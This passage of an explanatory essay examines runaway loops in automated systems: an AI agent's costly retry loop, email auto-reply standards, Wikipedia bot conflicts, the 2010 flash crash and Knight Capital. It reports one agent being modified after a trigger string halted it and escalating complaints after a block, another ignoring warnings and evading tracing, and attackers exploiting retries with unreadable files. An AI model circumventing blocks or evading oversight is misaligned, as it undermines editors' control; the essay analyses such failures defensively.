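4. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions.

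Nobody had attacked the agent. The numbers suggest that this wasn't a simple series of one attempt after another. Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four a second, and a call to a language model often takes several seconds. If each took five, about 21 calls were in progress at any moment. Churchill calls the loop recursive, so failed attempts may have started several new ones. If each had started two, 14 rounds would have been enough:

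1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383 calls

This is the same growth as with a reply number of 2, but inside one company's systems. It is a guess, because Churchill's account doesn't include the agent's log. Churchill also doesn't say whether the model chose each new attempt or the program made it automatically, or who stopped the agent.

The calls cost about $3.33 each on average. A $100 budget would have run out after 30 calls, or about seven seconds at the average rate. Churchill argues that the program should check such a budget before every call, and he is right that a spending report would have come too late. On Amazon's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026), a call appears in the log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. An alarm based on the log could have helped here, though a five-minute delay would still have cost around $4,000.

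Checking the budget before each call can fail when many calls run at once. If a program checks the balance for 21 calls before any of them is charged, all 21 can go ahead on the last few dollars. To prevent this, the program has to set aside the money for each call when it starts.

A budget would also have done little to protect the company's customers if the first few attempts had already changed live records. Churchill's other suggestion is that the agent should only propose corrections, and a person or a second check should apply them. For an agent in a public channel, the equivalent is a limit on posts as well as on spending, since forty copies of an announcement might cost only a few cents.

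### Why errors lead to more attempts

The model usually receives an error message as a new problem to solve. Its task is still unfinished and the latest entry in its context describes a failure, so trying again is an obvious next step, and often the right one. But an error message such as "formatting failed" seldom shows whether another attempt can succeed.

Some programs retry automatically, without the model choosing to. Hou and colleagues describe LiteRAG, a project in which the program requests a plan from a model. If the plan is badly formatted, the program discards the error and repeats the request until it gets a plan it can read. In an assistant published by the chip company NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again.

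Neither program limits the number of attempts. LiteRAG's discards the error without showing it to the model, so there is little to make the model change its answer. NVIDIA's sends the model a message that something was wrong, but every failure adds another copy of that message to the conversation.

A program can learn something from repeated failure even when the error message is useless. Suppose half of all errors are temporary, and each retry clears a temporary error half the time. The other half are permanent. After k failed retries, the probability that the error is temporary is

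0.5ᵏ / (0.5ᵏ + 1)

| Failed retries | Chance that the error is temporary | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 11% | 6% |
| 5 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

With these invented figures, a program that stopped after five retries would give up on only one in 32 temporary errors. Longer delays between retries would help if a service needs time to recover, but they wouldn't repair a corrupted record. The model could in principle decide to stop based on the failures in its context, but a counter in the program still works if the model keeps retrying or if the program has removed the earlier failures from the context to save space.

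The wording of an error may affect retries less than one would expect. In Gumaan's experiment with small models, the tendency to repeat a failed request came mostly from the request itself, and an instruction not to repeat it didn't help. To test this directly on current models, researchers could give an agent the same failed request with an error marked temporary, an error marked permanent or an error with no explanation, and count the retries. If the counts were similar, clearer error messages would do little to prevent retries, and developers would have to rely on limits.

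Anyone who can send an agent material can exploit its retries. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can't change the program but can submit documents, links or bug reports. A file that a tool can never read would be enough to start unlimited retries. An agent in a public channel constantly accepts such material from strangers.

Limiting retries isn't enough to prevent duplicate posts, because a post can go up and still return a timeout error, so even one retry may publish it twice. The agent could check the forum before trying again, though a new post may take a while to appear. A more reliable method is to attach the same identifier to every attempt so that the forum can recognise and discard duplicates. This works only if the forum supports it, and it wouldn't catch a post that the model had reworded and submitted as new.

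## Email auto-replies and Wikipedia editing bots

Email programs were sending automatic replies long before language models could write, and bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002. In both cases, people had to keep simple programs from reacting to one another endlessly. Email's designers wrote defences against these loops into public standards. Wikipedia keeps a record of every edit, so researchers can check how often its bots got stuck in loops.

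### How two auto-replies start a loop

Suppose Alice emails Bob just before she goes on holiday. Bob is away too, so his email program sends her an out-of-office notice. Her program replies with its own notice, Bob's program replies to that, and the exchange continues until one of them comes back or a mailbox fills up. This reply loop has a reply number of exactly 1.

An auto-reply program can get into a loop without a second responder if it replies to error notices. Suppose a shop sends Alice a receipt from an address that can't receive mail. Her program replies, and the shop's server sends back a notice that it couldn't deliver the reply. If her program replies to the notice, and that reply can't be delivered either, the server sends another notice.

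Moore (2004), *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, is the main standard for such programs. It also covers a worse case, called "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message sets off several more. A program that answered three addresses per email could have a reply number of 3. Moore therefore recommends answering at most one address per incoming message, which keeps the reply number at 1 or below unless that address belongs to a mailing list.

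### The empty return address

Servers pass each email along with an envelope, separate from the headers and text that people read. The envelope includes an address for error reports, according to *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a draft update of the basic email standard. The 2008 version (Klensin, 2008) requires error notices to leave this address empty, so if a notice can't be delivered, the server has nowhere to send a second one. Moore also forbids automatic replies when this address is empty, so Alice's program has to ignore the shop's error report.

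*Sieve Email Filtering* (Showalter and Freed, 2008), a standard for out-of-office replies, recommends putting an empty return address on every reply so that other programs don't answer it. This works only if the other program replies to the address on the envelope. Some programs reply instead to the visible "From" address, which normally belongs to a real person.

### Counting relay headers

Email can also loop without anyone writing a reply. If Alice's old account forwards everything to her new one, and the new one forwards everything back, a single message circles between them. Each server that handles the message adds a "Received" line to its headers. Servers can count these lines and reject a message that has too many. The 2008 email standard recommends a limit of at least 100. With a limit of 100 and two lines added per round, the message stops after about 50 rounds.

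Limits on the number of "Received" lines in a message vary. *check_loop*, Ivey's small add-on for mail servers, uses 100, as does the mail program qmail. Postfix allows 50, and SparkPost's *mail loop* gives a default of 20. A server with a low limit can reject legitimate mail. In a mailing-list discussion, *suspected mail loop* (2023), Graeme Vetterlein described a message from IBM that a limit of 20 would have rejected. It had 29 "Received" lines, all of which appeared legitimate, and one reply suggested that it had passed through mailing lists and a forwarding address.

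Counting relay headers doesn't stop two out-of-office programs from answering each other, because each reply is a new message and its count starts again. An agent's turn limit likewise starts again with each run. When someone raised this gap in *Detect mail loops in mimedefang* (Suter, 2005), Suter conceded that an undetectable loop could exist in theory but thought the header count was enough in practice. The count may be enough for forwarding, but the standards have two further defences for replies.

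### A label for automatic messages

Moore's standard defines a header called Auto-Submitted, with three main values. "Auto-replied" marks a direct response to another message, "auto-generated" marks a message such as a scheduled report, and "no" means a person sent the message. Responders should put "auto-replied" in the header of their own messages and not answer any message whose header has a value other than "no".

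If Bob's program labels its notice as automatic and Alice's program doesn't reply to labeled messages, the loop ends after one automatic message. Alice's program doesn't have to interpret the text of the notice, so it can be in any language. The label is even more useful with language models, because their replies can be hard to tell from a person's. It also works at any speed, whereas OpenClaw's guard against bot loops only limits rapid exchanges.

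But labels alone can't protect a program. Suppose Alice's program follows both rules and Bob's follows neither. Bob's program ignores the label on her replies, and its own replies have no label for her program to detect, so the loop continues. If 90% of programs followed both rules and the rest followed neither, both programs in a random pair would follow them only 0.9² = 81% of the time. The other 19% of pairs could still loop if they had no other defence.

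### Remembering who has had a reply

The second defence is to record recent recipients. Moore recommends that an out-of-office program send the same notice to the same person at most once every seven days. Showalter and Freed also set a default of seven days, with a normal minimum of one day. The program must be able to store a record of at least 1,000 replies, and should discard the oldest first when it runs out of space.

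Only one of the two programs needs a memory. If Alice emails Bob while both are away, and neither program uses an empty return address, the exchange goes as follows:

| Defence | Automatic messages |
|---|---|
| None | No end |
| Both programs use and respect labels | 1 |
| Only Alice's program uses and respects labels | No end |
| Only Alice's program remembers recipients | 3 |
| Only Bob's program remembers recipients | 2 |

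The exchange doesn't start again after seven days, because nobody answers the last message and there is nothing left to react to.

The program also has to recognise when two replies are the same. Showalter and Freed let a user send different notices to the same person, such as one about work and one about dinner. The program normally tells them apart by their text and settings. But if a notice includes the subject of the incoming email, its text changes with each new subject. Showalter and Freed therefore require the program to compare templates before filling in the subject. A language model that rewords every reply has no template, so its program would need to track the recipient instead.

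Some software lets users turn the memory off. Dovecot's *Pigeonhole Sieve* supports a later extension that lets users set the interval in seconds, and an administrator can permit an interval of zero, so that every message gets a reply. The memory fails if the other side uses a new address each time, as a support system might if it created one for every ticket. Senders can also easily forge an address, so Moore says the recommended measures limit the damage from attacks but can't prevent them entirely.

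Moore's definition of a responder is broad enough to include an AI agent that reads and answers one person's email. Such an agent should therefore already label its replies and not answer messages that other programs have labelled. Blocking repeat replies to the same person for seven days would suit it less well, since arranging a meeting may require several emails to that person in a day. A limit on replies per conversation would be more practical. Moore didn't consider instant messaging, so the standard has no rules for agents in chat rooms.

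### How often Wikipedia's bots undid one another

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia during the site's first ten years (2001 to 2010). It found 1,549 bots, which did jobs such as correcting spelling, removing vandalism and linking articles in different languages.

The researchers measured disagreement by counting reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article. They computed a short code, called a hash, from the full text of each version. If a new version had the same hash as an older one, somebody had undone the edits in between. They attributed each revert to a pair of editors, the one who restored the old version and the one who had first changed that version.

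On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while each human editor reverted other people about three times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. However, bots make far more edits than people. On English Wikipedia, reverts of other bots made up only about 0.2% of bots' edits, while reverts of other people made up 7.9% of human edits.

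Wikipedia's bots seemed more likely than its human editors to retaliate. In 46% of the English bot pairs with any reverts, each bot had reverted the other at least once, compared with 9% of human pairs. Reverts were typically about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues blamed a lack of coordination between the bots' owners. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between Wikipedia's language editions, and the researchers thought it had ended by the time they published, because Wikidata, a central database, had taken over those links in 2013.

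### Upkeep that looks like a fight

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disputed the idea that Wikipedia bots were fighting when they reverted each other. They found 561,936 such reverts in articles across seven language editions from 2001 to 2016.

When one bot reverted another, the median time between the edit and its revert was 62 days, much longer than one would expect if the two bots were reacting to each other. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on the same page. At most 4% of the reverts answered an earlier one, so the average reply number was below 0.04.

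Much of the apparent retaliation in the earlier study probably comes from counting reverts between two bots across all articles. If one bot reverts another on a page about Japan, and the second reverts the first on a page about Estonia, the two appear to be fighting back and forth, even though each page has had only one revert.

Geiger and Halfaker then looked at individual cases, using page histories, the bots' applications for approval and discussions among editors. One case involved a redirect, which sends readers from an alternative title to the right article. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later another editor changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the same redirect. This restored the old text, so it counted as a revert of Xqbot. But both bots ran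 the same code for the same purpose, and would have stopped if people had left the title alone.

The researchers applied this to the whole collection using edit summaries, the short notes editors leave with their changes. They wrote more than 60 text patterns for different kinds of work and checked random samples to see whether each pattern matched the right edits. About 96% of the reverts came from fixing redirects or maintaining links between languages. By their most cautious estimate, at most 4% of reverts were conflict.

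Their best estimate was about 0.5%. To get it, they kept only reverts that happened within 180 days, on pages where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once. Even among these 30,642 reverts, 27,635 were routine work, according to the summaries. An alarm based on quick, repeated reverts would therefore have been wrong about nine times out of ten.

How fast bots revert each other is an even worse guide:

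| Case | Reverts | Period | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addbot removing outdated language links | 146,614 | 20 days | 5 a minute |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II on one article | 41 | 4 days | 10 a day |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | 41 | 30 months | 1.4 a month |

Addbot was doing a job Wikipedia's editors had approved, and it finished without major objections. The other two cases were real conflicts. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the reference, and CyberBot II broke it again. The bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages before several editors complained and CyberBot II's developer fixed the bug.

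On Wikipedia, Mathbot maintained lists of mathematics articles and wrote its links in a longer format than necessary. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened the links, and Mathbot restored the longer format at its next daily update. Nobody noticed for more than two years. A limit on edit frequency low enough to catch this loop would have stopped almost every useful bot on the site.

The edit summaries worked better than counting because they described the purpose of an edit. But the bot's developer writes the summary in advance, and it can be wrong. While CyberBot II was deleting references, its summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources." Email's label is less vulnerable to this error because it only records that a program sent the message, not whether the program is working properly.

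Geiger and Halfaker were experienced Wikipedia editors who had both worked for the foundation that runs the site. This experience helped them interpret the records, but it may also have made them more sympathetic to Wikipedia's system. They published their code and samples, so others can check their classifications. Their evidence for routine upkeep is convincing, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia always catches real fights between bots quickly.

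### Wikipedia's rules for bots

English Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots to be harmless and useful, have approval, use separate accounts and operate responsibly. Geiger and Halfaker explain that a developer applies to a committee, the Bot Approvals Group, for permission to carry out a specific task. The bot must describe its work in its edit summaries, and its developer must respond to complaints. If the developer doesn't respond, the committee can withdraw its approval.

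Tsvetkova and colleagues report that bots also usually had to wait ten seconds between edits, or five when removing vandalism. A ten-second wait allows 8,640 edits a day, so neither of the two fights would have come close to the limit. The limit mainly gives people time to react before a faulty bot has changed too many pages.

Any Wikipedia administrator can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. The website enforces the block, so it works even if the bot's developer is asleep or the bot doesn't respond to messages.

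### An AI agent on Wikipedia, March 2026

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles suspected that a language model had written these. When they asked, the account said it was an agent running on Claude through OpenClaw.

One editor posted a string of characters intended to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the agent's account, according to ForkLog because it had broken the rule against unregistered bots. A blocked account can usually still post on its own discussion page. Several days later, the editor who had blocked it asked there what the agent was for, and it replied at length. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. Public code records suggested that the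 agent's operator had changed the program in the meantime.

The agent then wrote a complaint about the editor's conduct and asked others to submit it formally because it couldn't. After it lost access to its discussion page, it wrote about the dispute on its blog and on Moltbook. "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply," it wrote in a post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

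This looks a little like escalation, because the agent took its complaint to new places each time it lost access. But there were only a few messages, people had prompted some of them, and nothing published shows what made the agent write the blog posts. Some editors also wondered whether a person was pretending to be an agent. It is clearer that the block, which applied only to Wikipedia, worked after the string of characters had stopped working.

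The limits on editing speed did not stop TomWikiAssist, because it worked at roughly the pace of a person. If it had used a separate bot account, editors would have known it was a bot before they had to judge its writing. But such labels depend on the operator's cooperation, as they do in email. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used home internet connections that made it harder to trace. It had no label, so they had to recognise it from its edits before they could block it.

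That month, English Wikipedia's editors banned text generated by language models from new and existing articles, Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. People may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they check the results, and Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) adds that translation is still allowed. To enforce the ban, editors have to judge whether a model wrote the text, which is much harder than checking for a label.

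## Two automated trading failures: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Wikipedia's editors had days to deal with the agent they blocked, because it worked at roughly a person's pace. Trading programs can make more than a thousand trades a second, so a loop among them can do most of its damage before anyone reads a warning. Two American cases are unusually well documented because regulators could obtain the trading records. On 6 May 2010, a program selling for an investment fund sped up as the market got busier, and prices across the US stock market collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital spent 45 minutes making trades that nobody had ordered, and the company lost more than $460 million.

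### Futures, orders and liquidity

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The 2010 flash crash began in E-mini futures, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 leading American shares. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or $55,000 when the index is at 1,100. An investment fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because it gains on them if share prices fall.

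Traders send orders to an exchange, in this case the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A limit order states the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits in the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled orders. Anyone can see how many contracts are waiting near the current price, but not who placed the orders. Many traders use programs that read this list, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015). If sell orders greatly outnumber buy orders, the programs may take this as a sign that the price will soon fall, and trade accordingly.

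A market has good liquidity if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. Suppose buyers are waiting to buy 100 contracts at 1,000.00, another 100 at 999.75 and another 100 at 999.50. Someone who sells 50 contracts gets 1,000.00 for each and doesn't change the price. Someone who sells 300 fills all of these orders, and the next seller has to accept less than 999.50.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long. They often buy from someone who wants to sell immediately and resell to someone else moments later. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) identified 16 such accounts among the 15,422 that traded E-minis on 6 May. Over the previous three days, these accounts had made up about 34% of the trading volume, the number of contracts traded. A contract that changes hands ten times adds ten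 to the volume, even if it ends up with its first owner.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two regulators investigated the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their staff published the main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko and colleagues quote that report at length and add figures from the exchange's trading records. Together with the CFTC's complaint, they give the following sequence, in New York time:

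- **2:32 p.m.** The market has been volatile all day and liquidity is thinning. A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owns. The program aims to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.
- **2:32 to 2:42.** High-frequency traders, longer-term buyers and other firms take the contracts. The high-frequency traders build up a holding of about 3,000, and some of them then begin to sell aggressively.
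- **2:41 to 2:44.** The E-mini falls by 3%.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but their combined holding changes by only about 200. The price drops another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.
- **2:45:28.** Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders are left in the book, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds.
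- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to rise.
- **3:08.** The E-mini is almost back at its level before the crash.

By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts and the E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes.

### Volume mistaken for demand

Tying sales to volume is a sensible way to sell a large holding on a normal day. Over the previous three days, an average of about 2.4 million contracts traded per 405-minute day, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. On 6 May it sold an average of about 2,600 a minute up to the pause, nearly five times as fast.

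The feedback path ran through other firms' programs:

1. The fund's program sold contracts, and high-frequency traders bought many of them.
2. Those traders didn't want to keep the contracts, so they sold them on, often to one another.
3. Every resale added to the volume.
4. The program measured the higher volume and sold more in the next minute.

The program used volume to judge how much the market could absorb. But as prices fell, much of the volume came from firms passing on contracts that none of them wanted to hold, which the regulators compared to hot potato. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, warned that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

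In the last seconds before the pause, trading volume was high even though almost no buy orders were waiting, which shows how misleading volume can be. If 27,000 contracts were 49% of the total, about 55,000 changed hands in 15 seconds. If that pace had lasted a full minute, the 9% rule would have let the program sell nearly 20,000 contracts in the next minute, more than half of what it had sold since it started.

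The program couldn't have separated genuine buyers from resellers, because the exchange doesn't publish traders' identities. It could have watched the price or the number of waiting buy orders, both of which were public, and slowed down when either fell.

Engineers call this kind of loop positive feedback, the term that *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post, applied to the sell program the day after the regulators reported. A simple model shows when it gets out of hand. Suppose other traders would exchange 10,000 contracts a minute without the program, and each contract the program sells leads to k trades in total, counting its own sale and all the resales within the minute. The volume in one minute is then

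10,000 + 0.09 × k × (volume in the previous minute)

The product 0.09 × k works like the reply number. If it is below 1, the volume settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.09k):

| Trades per contract sold (k) | 0.09 × k | Volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 |
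| 12 | 1.08 | no limit | no limit |

The program could therefore work well for years while each contract changed hands five times, then sell five times as fast if each contract changed hands ten times.

Nobody has published the real value of k. Kirilenko and colleagues report that total volume was 14 times the size of the sell program, but this ratio doesn't measure k. If a program sells 9% of the volume, the total is always about 11 times its own sales, whether or not it caused the other trades.

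The real program also had a limit of 75,000 contracts, but that was too high to prevent the crash, and there was no limit on how fast it could sell. A cap of 1,000 contracts a minute would have limited its sales before the pause to about 13,500 instead of 35,000, regardless of trading volume.

### The five-second pause

The pause came from a CME safeguard called Stop Logic. Some traders leave stop orders with the exchange. These orders become active if the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to activate the next. In the final version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain that the exchange halts trading if a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6% at that afternoon's prices. During the halt, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no trades go through. The exchange then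 reopens the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day.

When trading resumed, buyers were offering 1,056.50. Three minutes later, the price was 1,097, according to testimony by CME Group, the exchange's owner.

The pause probably helped end the crash, but it is hard to be sure from a single event. Prices may have fallen so far that buyers would have arrived within seconds anyway. The pause also left the fund's program running, with 40,000 contracts still to sell. The program measured volume over the previous minute, so the heavy trading before the five-second pause would still have counted towards its next sales.

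Kirilenko and colleagues' figures suggest that the pause affected the buyers. They classified accounts that sold far more than they bought over the day as fundamental sellers, and accounts that did the opposite as fundamental buyers.

| Phase | Net sales by fundamental sellers | Net purchases by fundamental buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Fall, 2:32 to 2:45 | 83,599 | 49,665 |
| Recovery, 2:45 to 3:08 | 110,177 | 110,369 |

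The sellers sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall, though over a longer period. This time, however, buyers who meant to keep their contracts bought almost exactly as many as the sellers sold. The researchers therefore favour short pauses, which give slower traders a chance to place orders before the fastest ones act again.

The safeguard had two weaknesses. It responded to a sudden jump, so it allowed a fall of about 5% in smaller steps, much as OpenClaw's guard allows a bot loop that stays below its rate limit. It also halted trading only in the E-mini. Many individual shares and funds kept falling after 2:45, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Regulators later introduced halts for individual shares, which the next section covers.

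### The dispute over high-frequency traders

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency trading, which many people blamed for the crash, made it worse but didn't cause it. The 16 accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. On average, they also reduced their holdings by half in about 140 seconds or less.

The researchers found that these traders made prices move sooner. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all aggressive purchases (those that fill a waiting sell order), but 58% when only the last 100 contracts remained at a price and the price was about to rise. Their sales followed the same pattern when prices fell. This costs slower traders a little money on a quiet day, but during a crash it uses up the remaining buy orders faster, and the researchers argue that slower firms then become less willing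 to buy.

The main finding in the final version of the study is that the high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling didn't change as prices fell. An alarm set to detect unusual behaviour in those 16 accounts' holdings might not have gone off, because the traders followed much the same rules as on the days before.

The study and the regulators' report don't confirm each other independently, because the report relied partly on the study's first version. Two of the four researchers had been CFTC employees, and the other two were current or former CFTC contractors at the time. The researchers say that others are unlikely ever to check their results, since the data are confidential and the CFTC ended academic access to them.

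The best-known critic, Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex sold market data, called the fund's program a red herring. According to Euromoney, he blamed an unidentified trader who had bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, which used up the buy orders at all ten visible price levels. He thought the resulting burst of price changes then overwhelmed other firms' computers.

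Nanex also argued that the fund's program had only placed sell orders and waited for buyers, which would mean it never used up the waiting buy orders itself. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available. Hunsader's account of the 3,000 contracts is still compatible with the feedback path. If a reseller dumped contracts it had just bought from the program, the program's sales still started the sequence, and the resale added to the volume that sped it up.

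Menkveld and Yueshen have a different explanation for why buyers disappeared. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it represents, arbitrageurs buy it and sell the shares or a fund that tracks them, so a seller in Chicago can reach buyers in New York. Their paper *The Flash Crash* presents evidence that this arbitrage broke down, which left the selling fund relying on buyers in one market. They told INSEAD Knowledge that the shares whose prices first differed between exchanges were also the first to crash. They call their evidence suggestive, but if they are right, the 9% rule had a further flaw, because it measured activity in one market and could not detect that the seller had lost access to buyers in the others.

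### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with manipulating E-mini prices. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the market. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders too, so that other traders could see them but almost never bought from them. This tactic, called spoofing, made the supply of contracts look larger than it was, and other people's programs could react by selling.

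On 6 May, Sarao's program ran for more than four hours. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), it changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the book before he cancelled them. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and accepted the finding that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. A court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to Bloomberg News' *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020).

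Sarao plausibly contributed to the crash, but he is unlikely to have been the main cause. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. In its complaint, the CFTC (2015) said that prices typically recovered when he switched the program off, but this time they fell faster. It alleged that he had used the program on more than 400 trading days, and the others didn't end in a crash on this scale. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) also judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, and found the regulators' original account consistent with the data.

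Sarao's orders may still have weakened the market before the large sale began. Both his orders and the reselling distorted public market data that trading programs relied on, although only Sarao did so deliberately.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital traded for other brokers' customers as well as for itself, and took part in about 10% of all trading in American listed shares. It used a program called SMARS to split a customer's order, called the parent, into smaller child orders and send them to the exchanges. An order for 10,000 shares might become fifty child orders for 200 shares each. SMARS had to count the shares it had already bought or sold so that it would stop at 10,000.

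The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how that count went missing:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the share count to an earlier part of the program. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete. Nobody tested it again, since nobody was using it.
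3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Knight didn't require a second person to check.
5. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag switched on. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares it had already traded.

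SMARS processed 212 parent orders in this way, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. That is almost 19,000 trades per parent order and about 1,500 per second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. Its trades also moved the market. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%.

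This failure resembles the retry loop in which an agent posts forty copies of an announcement because it gets no confirmation that the first one went up. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS. The 2010 sell program received a misleading signal about the effect of its actions, whereas Power Peg received none. Knight's loop also didn't depend on other traders' reactions, so a study of how programs interact would not have predicted it.

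### Warnings and a failed repair

Knight had a chance to prevent the failure before the market opened. Between 8:01 that morning and the opening at 9:30, pre-market orders caused an internal system to send a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to find the fault after the opening either.

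Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped SMARS when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second.

The monitoring screen didn't help much. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. The account mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

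Staff then tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They apparently suspected the new code, since it was the most recent change, and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. The orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. If each server received an equal share of the orders, the proportion mishandled rose from one-eighth to 100%.

Reverting to the previous version is normally a sound response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault, and staff couldn't have known that without a diagnosis. Disconnecting SMARS from the market first would have been safer, because it would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to do this.

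Several simple measures could have limited the loss. The SEC suggests a second check of the installation and a comparison between the orders that entered SMARS and those that left it. A rule that child orders may never total more than their parent order would have stopped each order soon after it was complete. Knight had a system that automatically shut down some of its other trading strategies when their losses or profits passed a limit.

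Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The August 2012 loss was about 60 times larger. Knight settled with the SEC for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The case was the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

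### How agents in public channels differ

An agent can easily make the sell program's mistake. Suppose a company tells its agent to post wherever discussion is liveliest, and the agent writes nine comments for every hundred that appeared in a thread during the last hour. If other bots answer each of its comments, the thread looks livelier and the agent posts more. As in the market, the exchange grows without limit if each of the agent's comments leads to more than about 11 comments, including itself. Counting the different people who replied would measure interest better, but a forum may not be able to tell people from bots, just as the sell program could not tell buyers from resellers.

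Knight's failure applies even more directly to agents, because an agent can also lose its record of what it has already done. A counter of outgoing messages would have to sit close to the point where they are sent, since Knight had several checks on orders before they reached SMARS but too few on the orders SMARS sent out.

One advantage markets have over most public channels is the price, a single figure that everyone can see and that moves when something goes wrong. The exchange could set a limit of 6 index points in advance without knowing which program would cause a problem or why. A chat room has no comparable figure, since the number of messages is a poor sign of trouble.

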